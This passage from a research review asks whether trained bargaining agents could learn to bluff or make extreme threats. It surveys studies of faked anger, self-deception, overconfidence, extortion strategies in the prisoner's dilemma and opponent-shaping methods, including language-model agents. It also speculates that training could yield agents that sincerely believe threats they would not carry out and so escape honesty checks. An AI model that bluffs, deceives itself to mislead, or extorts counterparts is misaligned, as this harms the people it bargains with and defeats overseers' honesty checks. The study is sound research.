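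*The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef, 2013) reports two experiments. In the first, people negotiated face to face and demanded more from a counterpart who surface-acted anger, showing it without feeling it, than from one who showed no emotion. In the second, which used video, surface acting again raised demands, but deep acting, in which the negotiator tries to feel the anger, lowered them. Participants trusted the surface actor less and thought the deep actor was tough. According to Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, participants in the video experiment were selling a car. They asked the highest price of a buyer who was faking anger, less of a calm buyer, and least of a buyer who was genuinely angry.

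The experiment supports selection for feeling a threat more than selection for carrying it out. Real anger got the buyer a better price and faked anger got him a worse one, which appears to fit Frank's theory. But the angry buyer had made himself angry for the negotiation, and the experiment did not test whether he would have walked away from a bad price. A buyer who felt furious but would have paid anyway should have done just as well.

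Posed anger worked much better in Reed, DeScioli and Pinker's *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014). Proposers watched a film clip of a responder with an angry or a neutral face and read a written threat to refuse any offer below a certain share. According to PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats, making them seem more credible* (2014), 870 people took part online, dividing a dollar. When the responder demanded half, the expression did not affect offers, presumably because people believe that threat anyway. When the responder demanded 70%, proposers offered more if the face was angry.

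Reed, DeScioli and Pinker concluded that angry expressions are honest signals that make threats more credible. Their experiment showed that looking angry can raise offers. It didn't test whether people who look angry follow through, because, as van Leeuwen and colleagues point out, the responders were actors who never had to decide anything. If anything, the actors' success counts against the idea that an angry face is hard to fake. The strength of an expression may not help people detect faked anger either. In the *Padova Emotional Dataset of Facial Expressions (PEDFE)*, raters scored genuine and posed anger as about equally intense, at 3.37 and 3.46.

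Zhang (2018), in *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, suggests that angry faces could also stay honest signals because real anger is tiring and because an angry face may provoke a stronger opponent to attack. The risk of attack would only discourage bluffers whose opponents are able and willing to hit back.

Campagna and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation*, found in four studies that false anger gained negotiators little and did lasting damage. Climateer Investing's *Using psychological negotiating tricks can blowback on you* (2016), a repost from the British Psychological Society's research blog, describes the designs. In one study, 140 people recruited online negotiated their pay for a freelance task with an employer whose messages were scripted. Most accepted a final offer of $25 whatever the tone of the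 messages. When a different employer then offered the same $25 for the same type of task, more than half of those who had received angry messages dropped the first employer, compared with 17% of the rest.

In another study, 186 undergraduates negotiated working conditions in pairs, and the researchers paid some of the "employers" to act angry. Every pair reached an agreement. But in a surprise task afterwards, job candidates who had faced an angry employer invested less money in him, or none. In a final study, candidates were still reluctant to invest a day later.

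The employers who had faked anger also ended up angry. Kavka's deterrer, who bluffs while trying to change his own values, might therefore find that bluffing helps him change them. But the real anger didn't help the employers, because it came with distrust on both sides.

### Why the results disagree

The actors probably differed in skill. Viewers of the surface-acted car-sale video rated the buyer as less authentic, so the buyer's anger was faked fairly poorly. Jang and Bottom's *Tactical Anger in Negotiation* cites a 2014 experiment by Tng and Au in which anger won concessions only if the other side believed it was sincere.

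The effect of expressed anger also depends on the channel. Yun and Jung (2022), in *Anger Expression in Negotiation*, had 470 people in South Korea play the seller of a used phone. A scripted buyer either turned down the price without emotion or added that he was angry, by text, emoticon, voice recording or video. Two drama students performed the voice and video versions. On the study's scale, sellers came down by 9.57 with the neutral buyer, 9.97 with angry text and 10.80 with the emoticon. These three results did not differ significantly. Sellers came down by 17.84 with the angry voice and 15.11 with the video.

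Sellers who thought the anger was sincere conceded more. But sellers overall found it no more sincere by voice or video than by text, so perceived sincerity doesn't explain why anger worked better in those channels. The channel alone doesn't determine whether performed anger works either, since it backfired on video in the car sale although it worked on video here. The text result may be the relevant one for language models, which mostly negotiate in writing. Saying "I am angry" in text gained the buyer almost nothing.

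Other experiments have found that bargainers win concessions by sending angry text, and Jang and Bottom suspect that low stakes are the reason. Of the studies in a 2015 review of the field, only 6% tied participants' pay directly to the bargaining outcome. If points are worth little, a participant may give some up just to stop the unpleasant messages. Jang and Bottom recruited 156 people to negotiate a software contract by instant message for real cash, and offered some buyers up to $2.50 extra for coming across as angry. Those buyers did not win significantly larger concessions (*p* = 0.72). Sellers who thought their buyer was angrier also judged the buyer less benevolent and put less effort into delivering the product.

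These experiments also differ in length. The proposer with a dollar to divide saw one clip and made one offer, while the harm Campagna and colleagues found appeared after the deal. Anger can also prevent a deal. *Infuriating Impasses* (Yip and Schweinsberg, 2017) found in three studies that people were more likely to walk away from an angry counterpart. In *The Impact of Threatening Facial Expressions on Negotiation* (Majidi and Borhani, 2025), 50 students proposed profit shares to imaginary business partners and offered less to faces altered to look threatening (22.4% against 26.2%). That experiment changed the shape of the face rather than anyone's mood, and it presented the negotiation as cooperative, so it is only loosely comparable.

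No single experiment has varied the actor's skill, the communication channel, the stakes and the length of the interaction together. Most plausibly, a competent actor can fool a stranger once, for a small sum, but gains less from faking anger when real money is involved or the two sides must deal with each other again.

People also seem to find faking unpleasant. In the software negotiation, 11 of the 37 buyers asked to express anger earned none of the bonus for doing so, compared with 3 of the 28 asked to stay neutral. In a second study by Jang and Bottom, students chose between hypothetical negotiations as if sending an angry message meant losing about 26,800 points, although only 15,000 points were at stake. *An Angry Face and a Guilty Conscience* reports three studies in which faking anger made people feel guilty. Campagna, Mislin and Bottom, in *Motivated by guilt and low felt trust*,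 found that negotiators who used anger tactics felt guilty and less trusted.

In Heller and Mohlin's terms, this raises the cost of deception for humans, and it may partly explain why human anger carries any information. There is no obvious reason why deception would be similarly costly for an agent trained only on its earnings.

### Whether people see enough for commitment to pay

Only van Leeuwen and colleagues compared people's looks with what they later did, so their figures are the ones to set against the payoff condition for commitment. Treat the rejecters as committed responders and the accepters as bluffers, although none of them actually made a threat. Suppose the observers rely on a cue that is either present or absent. They pick the person who shows it, and guess if both do or neither does. Their accuracy is then

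½ + (*p* − *q*)/2,

where *p* and *q* are again the chances that committed responders and bluffers show the cue. An accuracy of 54.8% means that the gap between *p* and *q* is only about ten percentage points.

Of the responders who received the low offer, 29% rejected it. The generous offer becomes better for proposers only when at least 43% would reject the low one. At a 29% rejection rate, a cue can change the proposer's mind and make commitment worthwhile only if committed responders show it at least 27 percentage points more often than bluffers do. For example, it would be just enough if 60% of committed responders and 32% of bluffers showed the cue.

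| Basis of the judgment | Accuracy | Gap between *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 51.7% | 3 points |
| Photographs | 54.8% | 10 points |
| Photographs, angriest quarter | 61.8% | 24 points |
| Minimum for commitment to pay | 63.5% | 27 points |
| Always picking the more asymmetric face | 69% | 38 points |

Human observers fall short, even with the angriest rejecters. The asymmetry rule would clear the bar on paper, but the researchers found it only after they knew who had rejected, and no observer used it consistently. (Asymmetry is also a matter of degree, and for a graded cue the formula overstates the gap.)

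Van Leeuwen and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that making preferences even slightly observable can greatly affect which ones survive. They cite Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, but the results in that paper for barely visible preferences resemble those for invisible ones. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also cite a model by Nowak and others in which a little information about the offers a responder has accepted before is enough to sustain fair offers. A bluffer can build a record of rejecting low offers only by actually refusing money, so such a record is harder to fake than an angry face.

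Extreme threats need a much more reliable signal. If the buyer of the clock pays only when she sees a cue, a committed seller earns $11,000 when it shows and nothing when it doesn't, while a bluffer can always fall back on $10,000. Even if no bluffer ever shows the cue, the committed seller has to show it more than about 91% of the time to earn more on average than a bluffer. The human experiments give no evidence that people can recognize resolve that reliably.

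## Self-deception as a way to persuade others

In the experiments on faces, observers could barely tell who would refuse a low offer. The biologist Robert Trivers thought liars nonetheless give away enough that they benefit from believing their own lies. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, he argued that if deceit is basic to animal communication, selection must favor animals that can spot it. That should in turn favor some self-deception, "rendering some facts and motives unconscious so as not to betray" the deceit. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, wrote that Trivers's sentence might have "the highest ratio of profundity to words" in the history of the social sciences, although he also criticizes the theory.

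*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) gives the fullest statement of the theory. A conscious liar has to keep in mind both what he believes and what he is saying. The effort can give him away, for instance by slowing his answers, and so can his nerves. If he believes his own story, he has only one version to remember and no lie to give away.

In Frank's theory of anger, by contrast, the hot-tempered man really will retaliate, so other people are right to believe him. Trivers's self-deceiver convinces others of something false. If competitive training worked the way Trivers describes, it could produce agents that sincerely believe threats they wouldn't carry out. Neither a buyer nor an honesty check could catch these agents in a lie, because they would believe what they said.

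### What the critics dispute

Self-deception can seem impossible because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a deceiver believes his story is false and his victim believes it is true, so someone who deceives himself would seem to need both beliefs at once. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, follow von Hippel and Trivers and also count as self-deception cases where a person fails to take in bad news about himself and stores no accurate picture anywhere. Pinker would call that an ordinary bias. He reserves the term self-deception for a mind that holds both an accurate record and a false one, and in which the part with the accurate record controls what the other part learns.

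Other critics doubt that self-deception offers much advantage. *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011), a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers, argues that people who believe their own stories aren't lying, and that most people are poor lie detectors. The second point is more damaging, because if nobody can spot a conscious liar, he gains nothing by fooling himself first. Schwardmann and van der Weele reply that laboratory studies may understate how well people detect lies elsewhere. A spouse has years of practice at detecting one person's lies, and recruiters and loan officers often have training.

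According to *Understanding self-deception demands a co-evolutionary framework* (2011), von Hippel and Trivers also neglect the audience, which should have evolved to resist self-deceived displays. This is a version of Samuelson's objection about mimicry, but it is weaker for extreme threats. Suppose a buyer can read sincerity perfectly and knows that some sincere sellers are deceiving themselves about whether they would follow through. Because paying is worthwhile whenever the chance of follow-through is above one in ten, she should keep paying sincere sellers until the self-deceived ones outnumber the committed ones by nine to one.

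McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, suggest that people deceive themselves to spare their consciences. Someone who believes his own story can mislead others and still think well of himself, and any gain in persuasiveness is a side benefit. They also expect some people to appear confident despite being full of self-doubt, and others to convince themselves but nobody else. On this account, an agent without a conscience would have no reason to deceive itself.

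### What expecting to persuade does to private beliefs

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the theory on 288 people in Munich. Participants had ten minutes to solve 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test, and the researchers compared each person's score with those of three others. They then told half of the participants that they could later earn €15 by convincing an interviewer that they had scored in the top two of their group of four, and told the other half nothing about interviews. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two.

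The researchers gave participants a financial incentive to accurately estimate their chance of being in the top two. Each participant considered a bet that paid €3 if he was in the top two, and named the chance of winning that would make a €3 lottery ticket equally attractive. The computer then drew a probability at random. If it was higher than the number he had named, he got a lottery ticket with that chance of winning. Otherwise, he got the bet. Someone who thinks he has a 58% chance of being in the top two does best by answering 58%, whatever his attitude to risk.

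People who expected to persuade an interviewer put their chances at 62.0% on average, and the comparison group put theirs at 57.8%. The true average had to be 50%, so both groups were overconfident, and expecting the interview accounts for about a third of the first group's overconfidence. The difference between the groups was only just significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.049), and it is not significant without one very pessimistic member of the comparison group. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4% (*p* = 0.006). The journal version, *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), reports both experiments, with a total of 688 people.

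The payment for accuracy was a weak incentive. A participant who believes 58% and answers 62% is worse off only if the random draw falls between those two numbers, and even then his chance of winning €3 drops by only about two percentage points on average. If every draw is equally likely, exaggerating costs him an average of about a quarter of a cent across all draws. Some participants may therefore have inflated the number without fully believing it.

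Schwardmann and van der Weele checked one possible reason for doing so, a wish to look consistent to the experimenter. After the interviews in the second experiment, 24% of the contestants reported as their belief exactly the last number they had told an interviewer. Expecting to persuade did not inflate these contestants' beliefs significantly more than it inflated the others'. Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested the guilt explanation, using a task that measured how much people dislike lying. People who disliked it more did not inflate their beliefs more when they expected an interview. People who thought that confidence helps in interviews did inflate them more, but the evidence for this was marginal.

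*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) provides better evidence that the beliefs are real. The researchers studied international debating competitions, where organizers assign each debater a side at random. Debaters came to believe factual claims that favored their side and grew more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after debaters heard the other side's arguments for an hour, and when the researchers raised the pay for accuracy tenfold. A model that developers assign to play the seller is in a similar position, although the study does not show that a network would respond in the same way.

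In *Strategically delusional* (2019), Soldà, Ke, von Hippel and colleagues studied how people arrive at such beliefs. Participants answered 30 general-knowledge questions. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and then estimated their own score for money. The other half did these tasks in the opposite order. Nobody knew what the second task would be until they had finished the first.

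Participants who began with the essay overestimated their scores more. They had already argued their case before giving the estimate, so they may have persuaded themselves by writing, much as others did by debating. But some participants could also pick ten of their answers to check before the first task, and those who were about to write an essay chose in a way that tended to bring good news. Searching selectively would let someone deceive himself without holding two contradictory beliefs, since he would never have learned the truth.

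### Whether sincere confidence persuades

Confident people may be persuasive for other reasons, such as good looks or an outgoing manner. To isolate the effect of confidence, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave their contestants a partly random hint about their rank before the interviews. A contestant in the top two saw a ball drawn from a virtual urn with 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and a contestant outside the top two saw a ball from an urn with the colors reversed. Two people with equal scores could therefore start their interviews with quite different beliefs about their rank because of luck.

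In each interview, the contestant said one sentence giving the percentage chance that he was in the top two, and the interviewer watched him for a few more seconds. Interviewers earned money for rating the contestants accurately. Each additional percentage point of private confidence that came from the ball raised the interviewer's rating by 0.32 points. When the researchers held the stated percentage constant, the effect was still 0.29 points.

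Schwardmann and van der Weele judge that words and manner mattered about equally, but their figures suggest that manner accounted for most of the effect. Each point of private confidence raised the percentage that contestants stated by 0.26 points, and each stated point raised the rating by about 0.28, so the words contributed only about 0.07 points to the rating. A language model that bargains in writing has no manner apart from its words. Soldà and colleagues, whose participants persuaded in writing, initially reported that confidence made people more persuasive, but their published abstract describes this as only "suggestive evidence".

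The experiment with the balls shows that a sincere belief persuades, whatever its source, but not that self-deception helps, because contestants who saw a black ball had good reason to feel more confident. Expecting an interview raised confidence by four to six points. At 0.32 rating points per point of confidence, that would add only one or two points to a rating. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to measure this gain directly by telling some contestants about the interview only after they had stated their beliefs. Those who had known earlier did no better. But by the end of the interviews the two groups were almost equally confident, probably because those told later had also talked themselves into feeling more confident. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a contestant with a realistic view of himself would have done.

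If belief helps by hiding the signs of lying, it should help most against people who look for those signs. In a third of the sessions in the first experiment, interviewers took a three-minute tutorial on fidgeting, fast breathing and other signs. These interviewers did not respond to confidence, and gave higher ratings to the contestants who really were in the top two. But by chance, only 2 of the 48 contestants in these sessions saw a black ball without being in the top two, so the result could easily be a fluke.

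Some correlational evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, studied 73 first-year students in tutorial groups at two London universities. After the first tutorial, when most of the students had only just met, they privately predicted their own grade on the next assignment and the grade of every participating classmate. They earned £1 for each exact prediction. Among students with the same actual grade, those who predicted a higher grade for themselves also tended to get higher predictions from their classmates (the correlation was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks). Six weeks later the correlations were at least as strong, at 0.40 and 0.47.

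In the first week, students' predictions of their own and each other's grades were unrelated to the actual grades. So classmates were going by impressions, and overconfident students made better ones. But a student who spoke well in the tutorial might have impressed both his classmates and himself, without either belief causing the other. Apparent benefits of overconfidence have turned out to be artifacts elsewhere. In *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children’s Learning?*, highly overconfident children seemed to hold up better over a memory task, but this came from how the researchers had selected the groups and from regression to the mean.

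Lamba and Nityananda's data are also relevant to an objection in *It takes a thief to catch a thief* (2011), that someone who is blind to his own deceit will probably lose insight into other people's. In the first week, students who overrated their own grades also overrated their classmates' grades. There was no such pattern for ranks, and by week six it had disappeared for grades too. If self-deception does reduce insight into others' deceit, that would matter in self-play, where the same network makes threats as the seller and judges them as the buyer.

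### Overconfidence without an audience

A false belief can also spread without persuading anybody. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) models two players who can each claim a prize worth *r*. If only one claims it, he takes it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one wins the prize. A player claims the prize if he thinks he is stronger. He sees his rival's strength with a random error, and he adds a bias *k* to his estimate of his own. A positive *k* makes him overconfident. Players can't bluff in this model because nobody can see anyone else's *k*.

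When the error is always the same size, ε, and is equally likely to be positive or negative, overconfidence takes over the population if

*r*/*c* > 3/2,

and *k* evolves to equal ε. With errors that follow a bell curve, the threshold falls to about 0.7. Below that value players evolve to be underconfident, and accurate self-assessment is stable only exactly at the threshold. The less players know about their rivals, the larger the bias becomes in either direction.

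Overconfidence helps when prizes are large because the rule for claiming is then too cautious. Suppose the prize is worth 30, a fight reduces a player's payoff by 10 and the rival is sure to fight. A player whose chance of winning is *q* gets 30*q* − 10 on average by claiming, so he should claim whenever *q* is above one third. Under the rule, he claims only when he thinks he is the stronger player, meaning he thinks *q* is above one half. If he overestimates his strength, he also claims in some of the cases where *q* is between one third and one half. Claiming is even more attractive if the rival might stay out, because a weak player then sometimes gets the prize without a fight.

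Pinker's main objection applies here. Selection acts only on what the player does, so it could correct his behavior just as well by changing the rule and leaving the belief accurate. Someone who dresses too warmly could reset his thermometer to read five degrees too high, but then he would leave his potted plants outside to freeze. He would do better to change the temperature at which he puts on a sweater. Johnson and Fowler answer that a simple bias may be faster or take less effort than weighing the odds, and may be more likely to evolve. But lowering the threshold for a claim is no more complicated than inflating a belief. Pinker makes an exception for when an audience is trying to detect deception, because only then does the belief itself matter apart from the behavior.

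Extreme threats don't meet Johnson and Fowler's condition. The clock dispute is over $1,000, and smashing the clock costs the seller $10,000, so *r*/*c* is about 0.1. In that range, the model favors players who underrate themselves. The comparison is loose, because the winner of a fight in the model still gets the prize.

### A bluff that needs a believer

*The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) adds bluffing to this kind of contest. Each player has a fixed real strength. His believed strength is his real strength plus his overconfidence, and his displayed strength is his real strength plus his bluff. He claims the prize if his believed strength exceeds his rival's displayed strength. The model can also include a "system bias", which makes everyone more or less willing to claim, but the example below leaves it out.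 As before, if both players claim the prize, each loses *c*, and the one with more real strength wins the prize.

Take a player of strength 0.4 who faces an unbiased rival of strength 0.6. The rival both believes and displays 0.6.

| The weaker player's biases | Believes | Displays | Does he claim? | Does his rival claim? | He gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Bluff of 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | No | No | 0 |
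| Overconfidence of 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | −*c* (he loses the fight) |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | No | *r* |

If the weaker player only bluffs, he scares off his stronger rival but then fails to press his claim, so neither gets the prize. If he is only overconfident, he enters a fight and loses. He wins the prize only when he both looks and feels stronger than he is. If the rival also adds 0.3 to his own belief and display, the rival takes the prize again. The rival would then lose the prize if he became honest.

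A bluffer does better in this model if he believes himself, but that result depends on an odd feature of the rule for claiming. The bluffer in the second row doesn't take his own bluff into account. If he knew that displaying 0.7 would keep a rival of 0.6 away, he could claim the prize while knowing he was the weaker player. The model also leaves out the mechanism that Trivers proposed, because displayed strength doesn't depend on believed strength, so overconfidence doesn't make a bluff more convincing.

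Li and colleagues let overconfidence and bluffing evolve among 10,000 to 100,000 simulated players on a network. Each player competes with its neighbors and tends to copy those who earn more, copying each trait separately. A player who loses a fight risks a punishment that resets both traits to the lowest levels in the population.

Without punishment, the players with the smallest bluffs died out first. Among the strong bluffers who remained, the more overconfident ones did better, until the population had high levels of both traits. With punishment, the population never settled on a single combination, and players with little of either trait lived alongside players who bluffed a great deal and were moderately overconfident. Bluffing always evolved to a higher level than overconfidence.

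More frequent punishment lowered both traits slightly. They fell much further when Li and colleagues also raised the system bias, because players then fought more often and exposed each other's real strength. With certain punishment and the strongest bias, overconfidence nearly died out however many neighbors each player had. Bluffing fell to its minimum only when players had just four neighbors and the prize was large compared with the cost of a fight. (The paper's abstract describes bluffing as the less resistant of the two, but its results and discussion support the reverse.)

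Punishment probably reduces overconfidence more than it reduces bluffing, because overconfidence leads players into fights. A bluffer who doesn't believe his own bluff can avoid fights, and so avoid punishment. In bargaining, a buyer's refusal similarly tests a seller's threat. If training resembled this model, frequent refusals would do more to remove an agent's false confidence than to stop it from bluffing.

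### From strength to conduct

These experiments and models concern beliefs about how good someone is, such as a score, a grade or strength in a fight. Such a belief is already true or false when the person forms it, but a threat concerns a choice that the speaker hasn't made yet.

A false belief about strength can lead someone to carry out a threat. The overconfident player in the third row of the table does fight, and ends up worse off. A clock seller who wrongly expects another collector to offer $10,500 tomorrow will turn down $10,000 today. His threat to walk away is sincere, and he carries it out because he thinks it will cost him nothing. It is harder to find an ordinary mistake that would make him smash the clock, because he would have to believe something like "the insurers will pay me $12,000".

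The self-deceived threatener makes a different mistake. It may be right about the clock, the buyer and the market, and wrong only about what it will do when the buyer refuses. In Pinker's terms, strength is information that a decision rule uses, whereas a threat is a prediction about the rule itself. Inflating that prediction doesn't change the rule, so the agent backs down. But the prediction can also help make itself true, as in the model of Dufwenberg and colleagues, where a player who expects his threat to work becomes angry enough to carry it out.

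None of these experiments asked people to predict whether they would carry out a threat. Researchers could test this with the nine-euro game by telling half of the responders that they will have a chance to threaten the proposer, asking all responders in private whether they would reject an offer of 2 euros, and then making them that offer. If the responders who expected to make a threat predicted more rejections than the others but rejected no more often, that would be evidence of self-deceived threats. The researchers would have to keep the reward for accurate predictions small, though. If it were more than 2 euros, a responder who had predicted that he would reject the offer would earn more by rejecting it than by accepting it, and would no longer need to deceive himself.

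## Extortion by agents trained against opponents that learn

A responder in the nine-euro game receives only one offer, so a responder who rejects it can't recover the money later. But an agent in training may face the same opponent thousands of times. If that opponent learns from experience, carrying out a threat now can make it more compliant later, and the later gains can make up for the initial loss. Researchers have studied this mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

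In each round of that game, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. As before, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but two players who keep cooperating earn three times as much as two who keep defecting.

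### How to enforce an unequal split

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed relation between the two scores, whatever the other player does. They called some of these strategies extortionate. A player who extorts by a factor of 3 ensures that, over a long game,

own score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1),

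where the scores are averages per round and 1 is what each player gets when both always defect. She needs to remember only the previous round:

| Previous round | She got | He got | Imbalance: (hers − 1) − 3 × (his − 1) | Chance that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only he cooperated | 5 | 0 | +7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
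| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each chance in the last column is her previous move (1 if she cooperated, 0 if she defected) plus the imbalance divided by 26. Her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so the imbalance must average zero over a long game, which gives the equation above.

Suppose the extortioner's opponent has been defecting every round, so that both get 1 point per round, and then he cooperates once. He loses a point in that round. The extortioner cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and after that she keeps cooperating with probability 1/2 each round. This gives him, on average, 7/13 of a round in which he earns 5 points instead of 1 by defecting against a cooperator. His net gain is about 1.15 points, and hers is about 3.46, three times as much.

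An opponent who keeps adjusting his play to raise his own score therefore cooperates more and more. When he always cooperates, he earns 21/11, or about 1.91 per round. She earns 41/11, or about 3.73, because she still defects in four rounds out of eleven. Learning led to full cooperation in every simulation Press and Dyson ran, though they didn't prove that it always does.

The extortioner implicitly threatens to keep defecting if her opponent doesn't cooperate. She loses much less by carrying out this threat than she would by smashing a clock, because defecting always earns her more than cooperating in the current round. She gives up only the 3 points per round that she might have earned with a fairer strategy. So extortion in this game is fairly weak evidence about extreme threats.

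### Opponents who refuse

Press and Dyson's result assumes an opponent who improves his own score without considering that the extortioner might change her strategy. They say she can leave her strategy running unattended against him. An opponent who does consider that she might change it may refuse to cooperate, which lowers both their scores, in the hope that she will demand less. Press and Dyson suggest that she watch for such refusals and perhaps reduce her extortion factor, even to the fair value of 1. An extortioner who follows this advice is partly bluffing, because she may back down if he keeps refusing, which she couldn't do if she had left her strategy unattended.

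People resisted extortion in an experiment reanalyzed by McAvoy and colleagues, in which participants unknowingly played against a computer program. Participants cooperated in about 31% of the first three rounds. By the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with a strongly generous program but only 33.3% of the time with a strongly extortionate one, although full cooperation would have earned them the most against either. The difference disappeared when participants knew they were facing a computer. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long and people knew their opponent was a program.

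People are probably easier to extort when they know their opponent is a program. Unfair treatment by a program may bother them less, and they may see no point in holding out against something that can't relent. The second reason is the usual benefit of a commitment that the other side can see.

Extortioners also do badly against each other. In their comment on Edge's discussion page, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak wrote that if each player's strategy guarantees her twice what the other gets, "both get nothing". In the factor-3 case, each player's surplus over 1 would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each earns 1. An extortioner also earns only 1 against tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, because tit-for-tat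 forces equal scores.

Extortion limits its own success as it spreads through a population, because extortioners meet each other more often and do badly when they do. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that extortion evolves into less coercive play unless extortioners can recognize each other. According to *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), generous strategies that forgive defection take over in all but the smallest populations. But *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. A developer who trains sellers only against buyers, with separate networks for each, creates a similar situation.

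The share of extortioners a population can support depends on how the other agents treat each other. In a constructed example, all the other agents have learned to cooperate fully with extortioners. Extortioners do better than these learners until extortioners make up 44% of the population if the learners cooperate among themselves and earn 3, or 75% if they defect among themselves and earn 1.

Like spite, extortion does better when developers select agents for beating their rivals. Dyson noted that in a tournament run by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, an extortion strategy won many of its matches but had a low total score. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that extortion among people is also harder to discourage when being competitive earns a bonus.

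### Training an agent to steer its opponent's learning

Press and Dyson derived their strategies with algebra, but ordinary reinforcement learning usually doesn't find them. It treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, and researchers call an agent trained this way a naive learner. Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma typically end up always defecting.

Opponent shaping is training in which an agent takes into account how its own behavior will change what its opponent learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an early method, known as LOLA. A naive learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its expected reward *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ are the opponent's current parameters. A LOLA agent instead raises

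*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step the opponent is about to take to improve its own reward. That step depends on θ₁, so the agent can influence it. If punishing a defection would push the opponent's next step toward cooperation, the punishment gets credit for that.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method, M-FOS, that looks further ahead by treating each whole game as one move in a larger game. The opponent updates its policy after each of 100 such moves, and M-FOS learns to maximize its own total reward over all of them, without being given the opponent's learning rule.

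In both papers' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. Lu and colleagues also tested Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −100.

| Method and game | Score against a naive learner | The naive learner's score | Score against a copy |
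|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, prisoner's dilemma | −1.28 | −1.54 | −1.04 |
| M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.01 |
| LOLA, Chicken | 0.94 | −0.97 | −85.96 |
| M-FOS, Chicken | 0.97 | −1.03 | −0.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both methods beat naive learners and cooperate with copies of themselves. Foerster and colleagues found that 81% of LOLA agents paired with each other played tit-for-tat, compared with 21% of naive learners paired with each other. M-FOS also learned something close to tit-for-tat against copies, but Lu and colleagues had to train it against naive learners at first and gradually replace them with copies.

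Against a naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The learner scored less than the −2 it could have had by always defecting. A threat alone can't push an opponent below that score, because the opponent can always refuse and defect. M-FOS was also exploiting how slowly naive learners adjust.

Lu and colleagues removed that advantage by pairing M-FOS with an opponent that saw each new policy in advance and computed a near-perfect reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, better than mutual cooperation, and the two scores nearly fit the straight line that Press and Dyson's equation describes. As far as the researchers knew, no learning algorithm had discovered extortion before. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) later found extortion-like policies in longer games and in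 a grid world where agents collect coins. It also warns that a skilled agent may prevent a beginner from learning anything, which can look like shaping.

Chicken is a better test of extreme threats, because both sides lose 100 points if neither swerves. After its first update, LOLA tends to head straight. Naive learners give way, but two LOLA agents crash in about 86% of rounds, judging by their average score. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA as "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can influence a naive opponent without adapting itself.

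By these scores, LOLA would earn more than naive learners only if it made up less than about 1% of the population, much as the hawk-dove game predicts when fights are this destructive. M-FOS swerves against copies of itself and also gives way to LOLA, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its opening policy, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5. This looks like the advantage of committing first that Schelling described.

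### Language models as extortioners and victims

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted these methods to language models. Both players were gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Each round, a player read a description of the game and the last pair of moves and replied with one letter. The naive learner updated its parameters after every 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, and it updated only after 100 rounds, by which time it had played several versions of its opponent.

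| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
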